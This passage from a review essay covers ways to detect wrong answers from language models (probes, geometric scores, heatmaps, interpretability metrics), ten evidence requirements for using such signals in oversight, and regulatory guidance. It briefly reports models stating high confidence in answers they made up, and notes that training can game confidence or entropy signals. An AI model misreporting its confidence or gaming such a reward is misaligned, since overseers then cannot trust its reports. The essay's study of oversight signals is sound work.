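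*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same model, one that predicts the correct option and one that predicts the option the model will choose. The first was right more often than the model, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. A disagreement between the two could serve as a warning even when the model expresses no doubt.

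*Legible Failures* (2026) uses a disagreement of this kind to correct answers. In a task where models match items described in the prompt, a probe decodes the answer from the hidden state. If the decoded answer differs from the model's output, the method pushes the hidden state towards the decoded answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested. Unlike Roy and colleagues' steering, the push differs for each answer, and the prompt already contains the facts the model needs.

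### Scores based on the shape of hidden states

Some researchers try to avoid training by measuring how spread out the hidden states of an answer's tokens are. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three such scores on Llama-3.1-8B. For m tokens whose hidden states form the rows of a matrix H, the hidden score is

(1/m) ln det(HHᵀ)

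Two tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a hidden score of 0. If the second state is instead (0.9, 0.1), which is close to the first, the determinant is 0.01 and the score is −2.3. Matrix entropy is the entropy of the eigenvalues of HHᵀ, rescaled to sum to 1. The attention score is the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself.

Yeats and colleagues wrote short answers about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how many times a word appears in a list. They then changed the number to make an answer wrong, made the answer irrelevant to the question, or repeated it with contradictory numbers to make it incoherent. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a faulty answer has a higher score than a correct one, and the last three columns combine results across these subjects. Each figure is for the most severe faults and the best layer.

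| Score | Wrong: maths | Wrong: history | Wrong: counting | Wrong: all | Irrelevant | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Testing only on multiplication would favor the hidden score or matrix entropy, read near the last layer, but the attention score at a middle layer was best for history. When the subjects were pooled, all three scores predicted correctness only about as well as chance, because they differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

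The formulas may explain why the scores respond so strongly to other faults. Repeating a sentence adds tokens with similar hidden states, which lowers the determinant and therefore the hidden score. Matrix entropy has a maximum of ln m, so it can rise simply because an answer is longer. That would explain its perfect result on the incoherent answers, which were longer than the correct ones, and its failure on answers cut off early (AUROC 0.39).

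Yeats and colleagues largely removed the differences between subjects by comparing each answer with six copies in which they raised or lowered the number by 1, 2 or 5. The adjusted score measures how far the original stands out from its copies. On the pooled subjects, the adjustment raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. But the model had not written these answers. When it makes its own mistake, the wrong number may be the one it is most likely to produce, and the adjusted score might then fail.

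### Probes on new data

A probe can fail on new data even if the hidden state still contains information about whether the answer is right. Suppose right answers have the hidden state (1, 0) and wrong ones (−1, 0), so a probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If the pattern is rotated by 90 degrees for another type of question, right answers are at (0, 1) and wrong ones at (0, −1). The old probe then gives every answer a score of 0, although a new one with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists several results consistent with this explanation. In one, a change of writing style reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance performance.

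In the largest test, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes. They use a curve related to the risk-coverage curve, with the area rescaled so that 0 means random order and 1 means perfect order. The next table shows the results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The last column uses only the probability of the whole output, which requires no training.

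| Training data for the probe | Middle layer | Top layer | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The probe on the middle layer beat output probability on the dataset it was trained on but on none of the others. Of the 11 probes and combined methods compared on two models, only one ever beat output probability on new data for short answers, by 0.59 to 0.57. This fits the earlier comparison, in which HeadEntropy, without training, did at least as well as a transferred probe.

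Design choices that barely affect a probe's score on familiar data can affect it greatly on other data. A probe that averaged the hidden states of all the answer's tokens scored 0.58 on its own dataset, and one that used only the last token scored 0.57. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09. To address this, Stacey and colleagues rely less on the probe and more on output probability the further an input is from the training data. For short answers by Llama, this method scored 0.66 on familiar data and never less than 0.57.

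For long answers, output probability had almost no predictive value (−0.01 for Llama), and the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 on its own dataset to between 0.03 and 0.12 on others. The labels are part of the problem. When Stacey and colleagues trained a probe on another language model's grades and tested it with an automatic measure of factual consistency, it scored −0.08 even on familiar data, compared with 0.39 for a probe trained and tested with the automatic measure.

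A probe can also transfer between two tasks in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer. A probe trained on sentence comparison had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia had only 0.587 on sentence comparison.

In Campos and colleagues' tests on code, the probe's score fell from 0.829 on competition problems to 0.478 on practical programming tasks. The drop was smaller when the programming language changed. Across Python, C++ and Java, the score of the probe for Qwen3-Coder-30B's verdicts fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while the probability of the verdict stayed at about 0.64.

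They also tried to find the part of the hidden state that determines the verdict. They copied a few dimensions from the model's run on one program into its run on another, and trained the choice of dimensions so that the verdict would carry over too. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe limited to six such dimensions reached 0.728 after a change of language. For gpt-oss-20b, the method brought no clear gain. In some of that model's layers, copying the dimensions produced the intended verdict over 90% of the time, but a probe on those dimensions was close to chance at predicting whether the verdict was right.

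Much of the signal that transferred reflected the difficulty of the problem. After a change of language, the methods predicted whether a program was correct with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81. Among programs for the same problem, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.64. Such a signal can help decide which problems need testing, but it is a poor way to choose between two solutions to the same problem.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest positive results. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to check the names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes to flag the invented ones token by token. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC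 to 0.90.

These probes kept their accuracy on medical questions of a kind they had not been trained on (0.87 and 0.91). On mathematics problems, where a wrong answer need not contain an invented name, they reached 0.86 and 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best method without training. The probes' advantage was less consistent in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where semantic entropy slightly beat the linear probe on mathematics and token entropy beat it on trivia.

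The training data seem to explain part of this success. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text, however many examples they had. Probes worked almost as well on text by other models, usually within 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably respond to the text and to the monitoring model's stored information about its subject, and can't depend mainly on the writing model's uncertainty.

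The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84% of them, and in a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The same procedure labelled the training and test answers, so a probe could score higher by reproducing the procedure's mistakes.

Even the better probe detected only 72% of the invented items in Llama-3.3-70B's long answers when set to a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model and replace its answer with "I don't know". Substantially reducing errors this way also meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

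## What evidence a signal needs before it is used for oversight

The better of Obeso and colleagues' probes missed more than a quarter of the invented details in long answers. It may be good enough for choosing which answers a person checks first, but not for publishing every unflagged answer unread. The evidence a signal needs therefore depends on how people will use it. Any use that relies on a signal to separate right answers from wrong ones should meet ten requirements, each of which guards against a mistake that researchers have already made or exposed.

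### Ten requirements

1. The claim must be able to fail. "The heatmap shows where the model is looking" is too vague to fail, but "answers with more focused attention are right more often" did fail when Mann and colleagues tested it on questions about images.
2. The correctness labels must be independent of the signal. Obeso and colleagues used one language model to label both training and test answers, so a probe could score higher by reproducing that model's mistakes.
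3. The result needs an interval and a correction for the number of comparisons. Roy and colleagues' evidence that two models had a stronger signal before answering did not survive such a correction.
4. The signal must work within each type of task as well as across types. A probe for Meditron's medical answers did well on pooled questions but only a little better than chance within each set of exam questions.
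5. The signal must add something to the cheapest confidence score, which heatmap concentration did not do for wrong flags on chest X-rays.
6. The signal must depend on what the model has learned. Guided Backprop maps hardly changed when random numbers replaced the weights.
7. The signal must work in the place where people will use it. Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector at one hospital, and it gave heatmap concentration the wrong sign at another.
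8. The operator must fix the threshold before the final test, using local data. A threshold set at one hospital missed almost all edema cases at the next.
9. Someone must check what people do with the signal. Radiologists who could open a heatmap made about as many errors as those who could not.
10. Someone must test the signal again after any retraining, especially if the training targets the signal. Baniecki and colleagues trained a network to move its heatmaps into the right area far more often, and it became no more accurate.

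The width of the interval depends mostly on how many wrong answers the test contains. With 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.70 is uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction. Adding 9,000 more right answers would barely narrow the interval, but a test with 500 wrong answers would reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.03 in either direction. Trying many signals also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 worthless signals each have an independent 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

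Whether a signal depends on the model matters most when people treat the signal as information about the model. Question length can help separate correct answers from incorrect ones without depending on the model's weights, but people can't use it to find out what the model did with a particular question.

Retraining matters because a developer can change a signal without changing the answers. Mason and Anand argue that training can easily make a model sound sure or hedge, whether or not its answer is correct. They consider token entropy safer because standard training can't adjust it separately from correctness. But their argument doesn't cover training that directly rewards low entropy, since a model can earn that reward by putting all its probability on a wrong answer, such as Lyon as the capital of France.

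### Turning an intuition into a test

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to turn intuitions into claims that could fail. They also recommend comparing any striking picture with a baseline such as an edge detector, and measuring instead of inspecting examples by eye. If a method is meant to inform people, they recommend testing it on people. They present these as good practices and don't claim they are new.

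The worked example concerns neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves. The first version of the hypothesis is that these neurons are the foundation of how a network functions. No experiment could contradict this, because "foundation" is undefined. The second version predicts that networks contain such neurons. An experiment could contradict this, but a network could contain the neurons without needing them. The third version predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy.

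The strongest version predicts that ablating curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, with larger drops for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on combinations of neurons, which predicts a larger drop when researchers remove a combination that represents curves. The experiment can therefore favour either hypothesis, whereas the third version could only pass or fail.

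The same steps apply to the claim that a heatmap on a chest X-ray shows whether the network's flag is right. The table compares four versions of this claim with the data on enrichment, which measures how concentrated the heatmap is on the chest.

| Version | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Heatmaps show whether the network understood the X-ray. | No result could contradict this. |
| Weak | Some wrong flags have maps that favour areas outside the chest. | True for ViT-B/16, but also true of some right flags. |
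| Average | Right flags have higher enrichment than wrong ones. | True for ViT-B/16 at the NIH, with an AUROC of 0.524 (0.509 to 0.539). |
| Strong | At a new hospital, adding enrichment to confidence raises AUROC by at least 0.02. | False for both networks at both new hospitals. |

The average version shows why a significant result is not enough. The interval excludes 0.5, so the claim counts as supported, but an AUROC of 0.524 is almost useless. Chapagai and colleagues also found that ViT-B/16's enrichment did not beat chance for any single finding at that hospital. The strong version specifies the place, the comparison and the smallest useful gain. The 0.02 is only an example, and a hospital would have to choose its own figure before seeing the results.

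Enrichment may instead mostly reflect which finding the network has flagged. DenseNet-121's results in Hanoi fit this explanation fairly well, since most of the signal disappeared within individual findings.

The study also met most of the other requirements, including weight randomisation and hypotheses fixed in advance. Radiologists who had not worked on the heatmaps labelled the X-rays from the new hospitals, and the researchers corrected for the number of findings when they tested for shifts between hospitals. The analysis within findings is weaker evidence because they added it later.

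The researchers did not test how radiologists use the maps, but a hospital could reject enrichment as an automatic warning without that test, because enrichment adds nothing useful to the model's confidence. A study with radiologists would be worthwhile only if the hospital thought that people see something in the maps that enrichment does not measure. It makes sense to randomise the weights and compare the signal with confidence first, because those tests need only a computer and existing labels, while a study with readers takes up radiologists' time.

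The decision margin does better on the same tests. At every hospital, keeping only the half of the flags with the larger margins lowered the share of wrong flags by 6 to 14 percentage points. A hospital could therefore use the margin to order flags for review, but not to accept them on that basis alone, because too many wrong flags have large margins.

### When the procedure decides the result

A confidence interval usually accounts only for chance in which answers were included in the test. How researchers compute the score can matter more. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies this for scores that rate how interpretable a language model's features are. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

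One language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the feature's score is based on how good those predictions are. Researchers use these scores much like a correctness signal, to choose between autoencoders and to pick features for further work, even though the scores don't measure whether answers are right.

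Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features in each of two models, using four scoring methods. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions, one at a time, and also compared different autoencoders. With one scoring method on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. A researcher comparing two designs on a single draw could easily mistake a lucky draw for a better design.

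In both models and with all four methods, the parts of the procedure together accounted for more variance than the design did. This comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets the sum of four sources of variance against one. The comparison of 59% with 7% doesn't have that problem, since each figure is for a single source.

To see whether individual features kept their scores, the researchers used the intraclass correlation:

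ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. If these are 1 and 3, the ICC is 0.25, so a quarter of the variance reflects stable differences between features. When the researchers changed only the random draw, the ICC was between −0.08 and 0.35. They regard anything below 0.5 as poor. The ICC can also be low because the features are all about equally interpretable, which leaves little variance between them.

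With three of the four methods, the ten best features from one draw were about as likely to be among the ten best from another draw as features picked at random. There was little sign of this in the averages. On four collections of texts, the mean score from one method stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Rewording the descriptions had much less effect, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.65 and 0.93 for the same three methods.

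Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new random draws before interpreting any difference. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the texts, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. Their evidence is limited because they used only one scoring model and studied one layer in each language model.

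Researchers can check whether a correctness signal is stable by repeating the test with other questions, prompts and graders. Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests with five versions of each prompt show how much the wording can matter. Stability is necessary but not sufficient, since the huge activations in language models are very stable and still can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### What 80% detection means when errors are rare

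Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 500 of them are wrong. A signal flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags, or 30%, are real errors, and 100 errors go unflagged. The signal flags four fifths of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, but there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it flags more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Yet this is a good signal by the standards of the earlier experiments. If it has only two values, flagged and not flagged, its AUROC is 0.85. In those experiments, HeadEntropy averaged 0.736 and stated confidence averaged 0.655 on the same tests.

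The signal is very helpful to a team that can check 1,350 answers, because the flagged answers include 400 errors and a random selection of that size would contain about 68. If a system used the same signal to block every flagged answer automatically, it would withhold 950 right answers to stop 400 wrong ones. The error rate is 5% across all answers and 1.2% among the unflagged ones. A 1.2% error rate could be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

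The results also depend on how common errors are. With 50 wrong answers in 10,000, the signal raises 1,035 flags, of which 40 (4%) are real errors. With 5,000 wrong answers, it raises 4,500 flags, of which 89% are real errors. AUROC is 0.85 in both cases. Researchers often test signals on sets with about as many wrong answers as right ones. If most flags in such a test are real errors, that is weak evidence that most would be real in a system that is usually right.

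These figures assume that reviewers recognise every flagged error. If they miss half, they correct 200, and 300 of the original 500 remain.

### Evidence for different uses

Chaszczewicz describes a pattern in the history of saliency maps, attention weights and explanations for graph neural networks. Researchers present a method in a simple setting, others find that it fails a new kind of test, and later tests give conflicting results about when it works. Chaszczewicz concludes that we cannot assume these methods give reliable explanations on every task. A signal's record on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another, and the harm a mistake causes also depends on how the signal is used.

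A signal needs the least evidence when it is used for debugging. When heatmaps highlighted a patient's shoulder, researchers suspected that the network was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray. An engineer can test such a suspicion by hiding the region and measuring whether the output changes. The heatmap doesn't need a high AUROC, because the experiment can rule out a false lead with little time lost. It does need to depend on the trained model, because otherwise it shows features of the image rather than what the model uses. A heatmap that looks normal is not evidence that the model is sound.

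A signal for spotting drift has to detect a change across a population of inputs, but it doesn't have to identify individual wrong answers. The operator needs to know how much the signal normally varies and whether a change in the mix of cases could hide a shift. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, for example, DenseNet-121's enrichment fell for several findings at each new hospital, but its median over all findings changed by only about −0.01, so a monitor that tracked only the overall median would have missed the shift. Even after a correct alarm, the operator needs new labels to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

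If a signal determines which cases a person reviews, it must rank right and wrong answers within the types of task in the queue, and do so better than plain confidence. The most useful measure is the number of errors reviewers find with a given number of checks. Mason and Anand report results in this form for teams that can check 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs. Choosing outputs by token entropy gave an accuracy 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points higher than choosing them by signals computed from the text alone. The reviewers also need testing, because they may trust the model more when its answer comes with a signal.

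Automatic acceptance requires the most evidence, because nobody will look at the errors that get through. The relevant figure is the error rate among accepted answers. If that rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 accepted answers would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding none is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing in the same way that it is below 0.1% would require a sample of about 3,000 with no errors.

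A signal can have a low average error rate and still accept every error of a particular kind. Agreement between sampled answers, for instance, misses mistakes that a model repeats in every run, and everyone who asks one of those questions will get the same wrong answer. The test set should therefore include enough cases of each important type.

Withholding answers can also make a system look better than it is. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, gives the example of two phone apps that detect a skin disease with the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs as too poor to use appears more accurate, possibly because the photographs it rejects show the difficult cases. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases such a filter removes and recalculating the results as if the model had got all of them wrong. If an app rejects 20 of 100 photographs and gets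 76 of the other 80 right, its accuracy is 95% on the photographs it accepts but 76% in the worst case.

### What regulators ask for

The same example comes from the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices, which asks for much of the evidence in the ten requirements. The guidance mostly concerns whole devices but also covers visual explanations. The FDA warns that these "could also significantly mislead users" if they are not well designed and validated, and it wants manufacturers to test them.

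For studies of a device's performance, the FDA recommends fixing the success criteria and statistical analysis in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons. The people who determine the correct diagnosis should not see the device's output. The FDA generally does not accept a main result without a confidence interval, which must account for multiple measurements from the same patient. It suggests that data from at least three US sites may be appropriate, with results reported separately by site, equipment and patient group. When a device helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a study that compares doctors' performance with and without it.

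The FDA also encourages plans for monitoring performance after release, though it doesn't generally require them for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that a device is equivalent to one already on the market. The agency also warns that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. By the same reasoning, showing a doubtful heatmap or a low confidence score next to a diagnosis doesn't make an unsafe device safe.

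These recommendations are not binding. An FDA list of planned guidance included a final version of them. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so the document is probably still a draft. The agency has finished separate guidance on evidence about how people use a device. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that manufacturers had often been unsure when they had to submit this evidence.

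A person also needs time to examine a signal. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that clinicians who must decide quickly may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation independently. An explanation shown with the answer may therefore provide no safeguard in an emergency.

Regulators are also starting to match the evidence they ask for to how a system will be used. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two scales for judging risk: how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants refinements.

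The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has similarly proposed classifying AI systems by their level of authority and adjusting the required assurance to their effect on safety, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as guidance open for consultation, with a second proposal planned for 2026.

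American bank regulators have taken a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the earlier rules for how large banks manage the risks of their models. It contains no enforceable standards, according to another regulator's statement quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it excludes generative AI and AI agents. A bank that relies on a chatbot's stated confidence therefore gets no direction from it, although KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models.

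### Signals that fall short of the standard

Few of the signals tested so far would meet all ten requirements. A team with a small budget could reasonably object that a strict standard would make it discard information that costs almost nothing. Token entropy and answer length are imperfect, but in Mason and Anand's experiment, using either one to choose which outputs to check found more errors than choosing at random.

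The objection is right about some uses. Suppose a weak signal flags 30% of the 500 wrong answers and 20% of the 9,500 right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55. It flags 2,050 answers, of which 150 are wrong. A random selection of 2,050 answers would contain about 103 wrong ones. A team that can check only that many answers would find almost 50% more errors by checking the flagged ones than by choosing at random.

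But if a team that used to check all 10,000 answers now checks only the flagged ones, its reviewers lose the chance to catch 350 errors. A weak signal can therefore be a good reason to check an answer, but it is a poor reason to skip a check the team would otherwise do.

Even a signal that only triggers checks needs to be tested where it will be used, to see whether higher values go with correct answers. Mason and Anand found that stated confidence in four model families had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the models were most confident about plausible answers they had made up. Many of the questions were about things that don't exist, so the figures may be less extreme in ordinary use. But on questions like these, a reviewer who started with the least confident answers would find fewer errors than one who picked answers at random.

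Reviewers may also become careless about unflagged answers. A team can guard against this by regularly checking a random sample of them. In the example with 100 errors among 8,650 unflagged answers, a sample of 300 would contain three or four errors on average, so finding ten would be a strong sign that the signal had got worse. The sample also provides new correctness labels, which the team needs to adjust the threshold and to retest the signal when the model changes.
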